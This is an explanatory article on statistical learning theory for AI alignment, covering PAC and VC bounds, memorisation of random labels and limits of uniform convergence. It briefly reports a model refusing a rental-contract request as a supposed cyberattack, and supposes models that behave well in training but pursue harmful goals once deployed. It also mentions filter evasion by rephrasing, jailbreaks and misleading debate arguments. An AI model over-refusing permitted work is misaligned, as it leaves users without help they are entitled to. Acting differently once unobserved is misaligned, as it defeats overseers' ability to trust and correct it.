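# Statistical learning theory as a foundation for AI alignment: VC theory, singular learning theory and learning from fixed data

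## Learning from a fixed dataset and what alignment asks of it

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is how well a function that fits a finite dataset will do on data not used to choose it. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, including in situations those people never tested. The theory is relevant to alignment because developers shape modern AI systems largely by training them on data, and can check only a small part of what the systems will later do. The oldest and most settled part of the theory is offline learning, in which the dataset is complete before learning starts.

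### A filter for harmful replies

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants a filter that marks harmful replies before users see them. Its staff collect 10,000 replies, label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0), and train a classifier on them. The classifier labels 99 per cent of these replies correctly. What can the company conclude about the classifier's accuracy on the replies the chatbot will write next week?

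The theory starts from an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a reply and y its label. The 10,000 pairs are an i.i.d. sample from D, short for "independent and identically distributed": each pair comes from D separately, and D stays the same throughout. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions the learner can choose from, for instance every setting of the weights of one neural network. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; the simplest one is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training error of a function h is its average loss on the n examples of the sample,

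Lₙ(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and its true error L(h) is the expected loss on a fresh pair from D. The generalisation gap is L(h) − Lₙ(h). The company knows the training error and cares about the true error.

Had the company settled on the classifier before collecting the replies, the gap would be easy to control. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, gives

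P(|Lₙ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. This is why engineers keep a separate test set. But the company chose its classifier because it did well on these very replies, and the inequality does not cover a function chosen by looking at the sample. For example, a lookup table could repeat the staff's label for every reply in the sample and mark every other reply harmless. Its training error would be zero, but if one reply in ten is harmful and replies rarely repeat, its true error would be about 10 per cent. A guarantee for a function chosen this way has to account for how rich the class of candidate functions was. The classical measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

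The usual form of such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, from a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. As Delle Rose (2023), in *Computable PAC learning*, sketches it, the learner receives a finite random sample and, with high probability, outputs a function that does about as well as any in the class. Written out, a class H is learnable if there are a procedure A and a sample size n(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D, a sample S of at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. pairs gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

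L(A(S)) ≤ inf L(h) + ε, the infimum running over all h in H.

"Approximately" refers to ε, the excess error, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample is highly unrepresentative. The statement is strong because it holds for any D, but it requires the same D to produce both the sample and the later inputs.

Bayesian learning works with a distribution over H instead of a single function. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in; Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis assigns to the observed labels and rescales the total to one, and the result is the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution Q lies from a distribution P:

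KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence is zero only when Q and P are the same, and swapping them generally changes it. If a prior spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 classifiers and, given the data, the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is ln 1,024, about 6.9 nats, or ten bits. The same quantity can also compare a model's predictions with the true distribution, or a chatbot after fine-tuning with the chatbot before it.

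### When the data do not hold still

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, perhaps from an adversary, and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. For the filter, this would mean moderators correcting it on live traffic. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. According to *Learning Theory*, the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), online training can reduce the mismatch between training and use, but its bound covers only the average case, so single errors can still occur.

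In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine which data come next. If the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that pass the filter, every improvement in the chatbot changes the distribution of replies, and the original 10,000 represent the new distribution less well. Language models are trained in both ways. The long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus that developers assembled beforehand, is close to the offline setting, but later stages often are not.

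### What low average error leaves open

The best the company could hope for from the theory is a proof that its filter's true error is below 0.1 per cent. Alignment needs more than that, for reasons involving the distribution, the average and the labels.

The proof covers replies from D. UK AISI points out that training data fix behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere. Which of them training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at one function rather than another that fits equally well. In the worst case, a well-behaved model and one that pursues harmful goals once in use look identical during training. People can also cause the distribution to shift. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, notes in its account of a theory workshop that those affected by a published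 predictor may change their behaviour to get the outcome they want. For example, users who learn what the filter blocks will rephrase to get past it.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that around 2022 his DeepMind team had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions decently but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that far more capable models would surely apply the rule to new kinds of input. Irving replied that a current model, Claude Fable, had just refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. These are anecdotes, and in the second the model was only too cautious. But they show that a restriction can unintentionally fail to cover inputs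 it should, or cover inputs it shouldn't. Average performance on the old inputs would not have revealed either failure.

Rare inputs are a separate problem even if D never changes. At ten million replies a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means ten thousand mistakes daily, and a mislabelled joke and working instructions for a weapon count equally in the bound. A kind of reply that occurs once in a million is absent from a sample of 10,000 about 99 per cent of the time. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a fixed classifier errs less than once in a million, the company would need roughly three million labelled replies, all classified correctly. UK AISI raises the same problem for settings such as medicine or automated AI research, where one error could do great harm, and for attackers who search for bad inputs.

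Then there are the labels. Loss measures disagreement with the label the staff gave, y, and the company wants agreement with the correct one, y*. The two relate by

P(h(x) ≠ y*) ≤ P(h(x) ≠ y) + P(y ≠ y*).

More data from the same annotators can shrink the first term on the right but not the second. If the annotators regularly approve dangerous advice because it sounds professional, a better learner will reproduce that mistake more faithfully. Irving's interview with 80,000 Hours gives an example of how even careful judges can make such mistakes. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the solution. One winning strategy was to make a long, complicated and false argument in which neither debater could locate the flaw, so the honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere. Irving knows of no good solution, and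 he expects the problem to affect any method in which models help people judge work that is beyond them.

### Who pursues such foundations

Vanessa Kosoy aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares alignment proofs to proofs in cryptography. If a design is proven to be aligned within some model, the remaining problem is whether the model's assumptions hold. Someone still has to check them, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is very hard to know how results extend to new domains, scales and architectures.

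Kosoy wants a guarantee for agents like the one PAC learning gives for classifiers, one that holds for every environment in a class. An agent that is optimal under its prior does well on average over many possible worlds, but it will run in only one. Agents, however, face obstacles that do not arise in offline learning. In one world, action A might lead permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one, while in another the outcomes are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out without risking an irreversible mistake, so no useful regret bound covers both. Ruling out such traps is not enough, because an agent may need on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to guess a password of n binary digits, even though the password adds only about n bits to the description of a world.

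Offline theory is therefore background for this agenda. Kosoy observes that the case where the truth lies outside the hypothesis class has a rich theory in both offline and online learning, but is much less understood in reinforcement learning, the framework closest to agents. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameters give the same function, is even less central to the agenda, since his book on it appears among the bonus materials of Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.

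AISI's interest is broader and closer to current systems. Its agenda treats many alignment failures as failures of learning, and its open questions include whether one can bound the remaining probability of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) and whether measures of a solution's complexity can predict changes in a model's honesty. The institute has also tried to recruit from other fields. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to a forum of mathematicians, Irving (2025) announced a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project and named learning dynamics as one of those fields. The fund had grown to more than £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI pledged $7.5 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

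The research group Timaeus built its programme on singular learning theory, particularly the learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity without simply counting parameters. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) explains the reasoning. Classical statistical models were small and their designers chose their structure, whereas large networks begin unorganised and acquire structure during training. Controlling how these networks generalise therefore requires understanding how data produce that structure.

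In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit. It launched as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), but two weeks later Irving, its chief scientist, announced the new name because a formal-verification startup was already called Sequent. Resolution's founders include Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus. The nonprofit has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and had nearly 30 when it advertised for a head of operations in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

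### What Resolution expects to prove

Before a superintelligent system is trained, Resolution's founders want to be confident that things will go well. They want principled reasons to think that good behaviour in situations people control, such as training and evaluation, will carry over to situations people do not control. According to their launch post, Resolution hopes for asymptotic guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, and does not aim to prove guarantees of safety for neural networks. Under such an asymptotic guarantee, if training behaves in a certain way, a given protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as training time, data and similar quantities grow. Resolution would then try to move actual practice closer to those assumptions, while accepting that they may never strictly hold.

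This is weaker than a PAC bound in two respects. First, a PAC bound gives a sample size n(ε, δ), whereas an asymptotic result need not show how much training is enough. Second, the result assumes something about training that would otherwise have to be proved as a theorem about networks. The founders also expect limits to what singular learning theory can contribute. It may identify the "knobs", the moments in training when an intervention matters most, but not where to set them. People would decide what behaviour to reward using scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help them supervise other AI systems. The founders write that all of these bets could fail.

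Sceptics point out that theory has trailed practice in deep learning, and supporters of theory largely agree. Resolution acknowledges that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. UK AISI describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and their theoretical models, and says that even everyday tools such as batch sizes, learning rates and normalisation layers lack a satisfactory explanation. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work.

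He still argues for theory because all of those experiments concern systems below superhuman level. He expects a sharp change when models pass the point at which people can judge their work, and a mathematical model can at least describe conditions that no present experiment reaches. This argument depends on such a change occurring, which he believes but cannot demonstrate. It also depends on having enough time before superintelligence arrives. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces a group within the same organisation that will work on the theory of agents. Gillen considers the group's research, like most work on AI safety, unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

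## How VC theory bounds the error of a linear classifier

VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, provides a guarantee for a classifier that someone chose by looking at the sample. The whole argument already appears in a very simple kind of filter. Suppose the company's software reduces each reply to two scores, x₁ for hostile wording and x₂ for technical detail about weapons, so that every reply becomes a point in the plane. The filter is a straight line with one side marked harmful:

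h(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b, and 0 otherwise.

The class H contains one such function for every choice of w₁, w₂ and b. The company chooses the line that makes the fewest mistakes on its 10,000 labelled replies, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

### From one line to a finite list

For a line fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality already settles the matter. Setting its right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is at most

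√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

which is about 0.014 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, explain why this fails for a line chosen after the sample is drawn. Every line has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is misleading, and Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that each set has a small probability. Different lines have different unlucky samples, so the sample the company drew may well be unlucky for some line. If the company then picks the line with the lowest training error, it is likely to pick such a line, because a misleadingly low error looks the same as a good fit.

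For example, if 1,024 classifiers label replies by independent coin flips and are all tested on the same ten replies, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. A classifier chosen for getting all ten right has a training error of zero but a true error of one half.

If H is a finite list of N functions, the repair is to add up the chances of failure. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

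P(some h in H has |Lₙ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list therefore has a gap of at most √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)). Because N enters only through its logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the length of the list, from 0.023 for a thousand lines to 0.030 for a million. The same formula applies to test sets. A company that compares 1,000 finished classifiers on one test set of 10,000 replies and keeps the winner should trust the winner's score to within 0.023, rather than the 0.014 that would apply to a single classifier. Bousquet and colleagues also point out that log N is the number of bits needed to specify one function on the list, which is the idea behind error bounds based on compression.

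Two lines that almost coincide label nearly every reply alike and fail on nearly the same samples, but the union bound still adds their failure probabilities as if there were no overlap. For the class of all lines, N is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### Counting labellings instead of lines

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by counting the different ways in which lines can label a finite set of points. The obstacle is the true error, which depends on how a line labels every point in the plane. They replaced it with the error on a second sample of n replies, often called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof and nobody has to collect it. Write L′ₙ(h) for the error on this second sample. If n ≥ 2/ε², then

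P(some h has |Lₙ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 P(some h has |Lₙ(h) − L′ₙ(h)| > ε/2).

To see why, suppose some line's error on the real sample differs from its true error by more than ε. We can choose such a line before drawing the ghost sample, so it is a fixed function relative to that sample. By Chebyshev's inequality (a bound on how far an average strays from its expected value), the line's error on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true error at least half the time. When it is, the line's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The event on the right is therefore at least half as likely as the event on the left.

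Next, we pool the 2n replies and split them at random into two halves. This changes no probabilities, because all the replies were drawn independently from D. The 2n replies have only finitely many possible labellings. Each labelling makes a fixed set of mistakes, so the only randomness is in how many of those mistakes fall into each half. For any one labelling, the chance that the error rates on the two halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). We can then apply a union bound over the labellings, because the list of labellings depends on the 2n replies and not on how we split them.

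The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that H can give to m points. Putting the steps together gives the theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved:

P(some h in H has |Lₙ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

They presented it as an extension of Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of a single event approaches its probability as trials accumulate. They asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, which is called uniform convergence. The events can be of any kind, such as the presence of a trigger that sets off a planted behaviour in a model.

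The theorem is useful only if Π grows slowly. There are 2ᵐ ways to label m points, and if H could produce all of them, the factor Π(2n) would grow much faster than the exponential could shrink. Some classes produce far fewer labellings, as in one of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's examples. If each classifier in H labels every score up to some threshold as harmless, then H can label m scores in only m + 1 ways, one for each place the threshold can fall among them.

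### Three points, but never four

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Lines shatter any three points that form a triangle. Two of the eight possible labellings give all three points the same label, and a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces them. In each of the other six, one corner differs from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner. Lines can't shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from both its neighbours. But the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, so the triangle is enough to show that the VC dimension of lines is at least three.

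No set of four points can be given every possible labelling by a line. Each side of a line is convex, meaning that if two points are on the same side, so is the whole segment between them. Suppose one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge. If that point is labelled harmful and the other three harmless, any line with the three corners on its harmless side has the whole triangle on that side, including the point that should be harmful. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. If one pair of opposite corners is labelled harmful and the other pair harmless, the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line, which is impossible. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

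When no three of m points lie on a line, lines can produce m² − m + 2 labellings of them. For four points, that is 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the 20,000 points in the company's sample and its ghost sample together, it is about 400 million out of 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 6,000 digits. Because lines cannot shatter any set of four points, they can produce only a tiny fraction of the labellings of a large set.

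Sauer's lemma proves that this happens in every class. If H has VC dimension d, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ for m ≥ d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The proof by induction in Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, is short. Write the labellings of m points as the rows of a table, with one column per point, and delete the last column. Some rows now coincide in pairs, since H could give the last point either label while treating the others alike. The distinct rows that remain are labellings of m − 1 points by a class of VC dimension at most d. The rows that occurred twice form a class of dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter some set of points, the original table shatters that set with the last point added. The size of the original table is the sum of these two counts. Bounding each count by the lemma for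 m − 1 points, and adding them with Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, gives the formula for m.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version of this in 1971, showing that a growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or is at most mᵏ + 1 for some fixed k.

### How large the bound is

It remains to put (2en/d)ᵈ in place of Π(2n), set the right-hand side of the theorem equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

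|L(h) − Lₙ(h)| ≤ √((8/n)(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))).

For the company's filter, d = 3, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The term d ln(2en/d) is 29.4 and the term ln(4/δ) is 4.4, so the bound is about 0.16, about twelve times the 0.014 for a line fixed in advance. If the chosen line gets 1 per cent of the sample wrong, its true error is at most about 17 per cent.

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Mohri gives a sharper version based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels. This version bounds the gap by √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.086. If the computer stores w₁, w₂ and b as 32-bit numbers, it can represent at most 2⁹⁶ lines, and the cruder bound for finite lists gives an even smaller value, 0.059. Unlike the VC bound, which does not depend on precision, the finite-list bound grows with every extra digit.

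Bousquet and colleagues give the VC dimension of linear classifiers on k scores as k + 1, so the bound grows with the number of scores. A filter that used 1,000 scores and the same 10,000 replies would have a bound of about 1.8, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.16 again would require nearly three million labelled replies.

The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. For example, the classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(tx) have one parameter, t, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern.

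A low VC dimension limits the gap between training error and true error, but both can still be high. Suppose harmful replies sit at two opposite corners of a square and harmless ones at the other two, with equal numbers at each corner. Every line then misclassifies at least a quarter of the replies, and the bound guarantees only that the company will see this in the training error.

### What the guarantee covers

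The theorem is that, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every function in H has a gap no larger than the bound. The bound has to be looser to hold for every distribution, with high probability, and for every function in H at once.

The probability 1 − δ is over draws of the training sample, not over future replies. If many companies each drew their own 10,000 replies, the bound would fail for at most one in twenty of them, and a company couldn't tell from its training error whether it was one of those.

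Like a PAC guarantee, the theorem holds for every D, but Bousquet and colleagues note that a bound valid for all distributions may be loose for most of them. For example, if the replies only ever fall on ten spots in the plane, lines can produce at most 92 labellings, however large the sample is. Putting 92 in place of the growth function reduces the bound from 0.16 to 0.084. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, for a particular D, uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on a random sample, divided by n, goes to zero. To use this condition, however, the company would need to know something about D beforehand.

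The theorem is attractive for safety because it holds for every function in H, however the company chose its line. Even if an adversary studied the sample and picked the line with the largest gap, the bound would hold with the same probability. But this means the bound has to be loose enough to cover the worst function in H, even if training would never produce it, and the formula has no term for the learner's inductive bias.

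The theorem bounds the average error over D, and the sample contains few examples of any rare kind of reply. If one reply in a hundred concerns medicines, the sample contains about a hundred of them. The VC bound on the error among those replies is about 1.26, which is above the maximum possible error of 1, so a filter that looks excellent overall could get every reply about medicines wrong without contradicting the theorem.

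Two linear classifiers can also agree on D and differ outside it. Suppose that in the company's data hostile wording and technical detail always rise together, so that all replies lie along a diagonal. Two lines that cross the diagonal at the same place but at different angles label all these replies identically, so they have the same training error, the same true error and the same VC bound. But they can label a calmly worded reply full of technical detail differently, because it lies off the diagonal, and a user may ask for such a reply next month.

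### When learning is possible at all

Uniform convergence immediately shows that minimising training error works. Let h* be the best line in H and ĥ the one with the lowest training error. If every gap is at most ε, then

L(ĥ) ≤ Lₙ(ĥ) + ε ≤ Lₙ(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

For a class of finite VC dimension, ε goes to zero as n grows, so with enough data the error of ĥ gets arbitrarily close to that of the best line.

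The fundamental theorem of statistical learning adds the converse. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states it for functions with two possible outputs and a loss of 1 per mistake. In this setting, H is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, which is also exactly when uniform convergence holds and when minimising training error is a successful way to learn. So if minimising training error fails on a class however much data there is, no other method can PAC learn that class. The theorem is about data, not computing time, and finding the function with the fewest training mistakes can be very hard even in a learnable class.

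The converse rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points, and let D choose uniformly among them. The learner sees n examples, so at least n of the points are missing from its sample. For any unseen point, each labelling of the 2n points has a partner that differs from it only at that point. The learner receives the same sample under both labellings, so it gives the same answer and is wrong under one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it therefore errs on half of the unseen points, and its average error is at least 1/4. For at least one labelling, the error averaged over samples must then be at least 1/4. Because the error lies between 0 and 1, it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for that labelling. Since H shatters the set, it contains a function with no error on the same labelling.

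If H has infinite VC dimension, this construction works for any n, so no amount of data is enough. One such class is the set of lookup tables that can give any reply any label. For lines in the plane, the construction works only for a sample of one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that a learner needs prior knowledge of its task, which here means a restriction on H. The theorem does not specify which restriction to choose.

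Classes of finite VC dimension also have lower bounds on error. Mohri cites a 1999 result of Anthony and Bartlett that, for any learning procedure, there is a D for which, with probability at least 1/64, the learned function's error exceeds the best in the class by more than √(d/(320n)). For a linear filter with 1,000 scores and 10,000 replies, that is an excess of about 1.8 percentage points for some D, while the upper bound for the same filter is vacuous. Both bounds imply that the data required grow roughly in proportion to d, but they leave a wide range for the amount needed in a given case.

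### The VC dimension of neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and applies a fixed function to it, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so networks of this sort are piecewise linear. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

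c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants. Unless a network is almost as deep as it has weights, the two expressions grow at the same rate. Counted by the number of units U instead of layers, the largest dimension is proportional to WU.

The effect of depth on a network's VC dimension depends on the type of unit. With step units and W weights, the dimension grows as W log W regardless of depth. With piecewise linear units it grows in proportion to depth, and with curved polynomial pieces the best known upper bounds allow at most a quadratic dependence on depth. The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues also suggests that weights near the input raise the VC dimension more than weights near the output, because they affect every later layer.

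Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound by constructing a network that stores a lookup table. The table has p rows and q columns, filled with any pattern of zeros and ones. Each row gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and the network uses these p numbers as weights. The input specifies a row and a column. The first layer selects the number for that row, and the later layers extract its digits in order until they reach the one for that column, which is the output. A network with a number of weights proportional to p + q can therefore reproduce all pq entries. Earlier constructions extracted one digit at a time. Bartlett and colleagues extracted several at once, which added the logarithmic factor to the bound, and they proved that this technique cannot improve the bound further.

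A trained network is unlikely to look like this, and the construction needs weights with as many digits as the table has columns. Real computers store a limited number of digits, so the bound for finite lists applies as well. With 32-bit weights, a design with W weights allows at most 2 to the power 32W different networks. But if the company replaced its line with a neural network, 10,000 labelled replies would give an error bound below 1 only for networks of up to about 900 weights. For a network with a million weights, which is small by present standards, the company would need at least 11 million labelled replies to get a bound below 1.

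In practice, larger networks often do better on new data, even though these bounds get worse with each added weight. The two are compatible because the no-free-lunch argument shows that some distributions require that much data, and the distributions people care about may not be among them. Ordinary training can make large networks fit even randomly assigned labels, so trained networks can use capacity that the VC dimension measures. If they behave like members of a much smaller class on other data, that class must depend on the data as well as the network.

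## Networks that memorise random labels, and error bounds based on compression

The best-known evidence that networks can memorise comes from an experiment on image classifiers by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used the standard datasets CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes). They trained several common networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser and settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no classifier can predict them for new images better than chance.

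The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The researchers had expected it to fail or slow down a lot. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for training without added regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated fits).

| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
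|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The two Inception runs on CIFAR-10 had the same hypothesis class, number of examples and training error, but one had a generalisation gap of 14 points and the other a gap of 90. A bound on the gap that depends only on those three factors has to hold for both runs, so it can't be lower than 90 points.

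The networks also fitted training data whose images were made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, training accuracy stayed perfect and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

Regularisation did not always prevent this. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training), Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, though the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on. On the true labels, removing all regularisation lowered Inception's test accuracy from 78 to 60 per cent, while random guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Regularisation therefore helped, but it could not be the main reason the networks did well on new images.

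### A small network that fits any labels

Memorising n labels does not even take a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any values to any n distinct points in d dimensions. The network computes

c(x) = Σ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), the sum running over j = 1, …, n.

First, choose a direction a along which the n points have different positions, and number the points so that these positions are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Then place one threshold just before each position, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so w₁ alone determines the output there. The first two units are active at the second point, and since w₁ is already fixed, w₂ can be set to give the required output. Setting the remaining weights in order in the same way fits all n labels.

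For the company's 10,000 replies with two scores each, this takes 20,002 weights. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, it takes 102,352. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights. The proof does not cover it because its design is different, but the experiment shows that it has enough capacity too.

If the company used a network of this kind with 2n units, it could shatter the 2n replies in the VC proof. The growth function Π(2n) would be 2²ⁿ, and the VC theorem's bound on the probability of a gap above ε would become

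4 · 2²ⁿ exp(−nε²/8).

This is above 1 unless ε is greater than about 3.3, and no gap can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. More data does not help if the network grows with it. A sharper proof would not help either, because when the class can shatter 2n points, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a good guarantee that holds for every distribution. A useful bound therefore has to depend on the data or on which functions training tends to choose.

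Zhang and colleagues looked for such a tendency in linear models. If SGD starts from zero weights and fits the data exactly, it finds the solution with the shortest weight vector, or smallest norm. This kind of solution had a test error of 1.2 per cent on handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so the norm alone does not predict which solution will do better.

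### Bounds on the functions that training finds

Later bounds often used norms anyway, such as the distance between a network's trained weights and its random starting weights. Researchers hoped that SGD stays within a small part of the class, where uniform convergence would hold. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how these bounds change as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks fitted 99 per cent of the data by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the norms in them grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. One possible explanation was that the networks' margins are unusually large only near the training data, but *Explaining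 generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of norm could help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1. The first part of each input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so this part reveals the label. The second part is random Gaussian noise in far more than n dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. The resulting weights on the first part are 2nu. The weights on the second part are the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

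The classifier is right whenever its output times y is positive. The first part of any input contributes 4 to this product. A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the stored sum and contributes close to zero, so the total is about 4 and the classifier is right. A training input's own noise is in the sum and contributes 32, for a total of 36. But if we reverse the noise of a training input and keep its label, the total is 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong. The classifier therefore has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed.

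Uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound here because the reversed copy is as likely a sample as the original. Suppose we exclude unlucky samples and keep a collection with total probability of at least 3/4. With probability at least 1/2, a sample and its reversed copy are then both in the collection. For nearly all such samples, the bound must hold for the classifier trained on the original when its error is measured on the reversed copy. That error is 1 while the classifier's true error is near 0, so the bound has to be nearly 1. This is true even if the class contains only functions that training produces, all with tiny true error.

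They found the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on points from two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data. If so, a network can have a low error rate and still fail on many inputs that anyone with the training set could construct.

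The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. Existing techniques give bounds of this kind. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated in one direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter argue that even these are nearly vacuous in their examples. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

### Two ways to rescue uniform convergence

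*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts that uniform convergence can fail for the trained classifier, and applies it instead to a different classifier, called a surrogate. The surrogate should behave like the trained classifier on new data but depend less on the details of the sample. In one example, inputs are strings of bits, and the trained classifier is wrong only on training inputs with every bit flipped. Its true error is tiny, but uniform convergence fails because a sample made of those flipped inputs is just as likely as the original.

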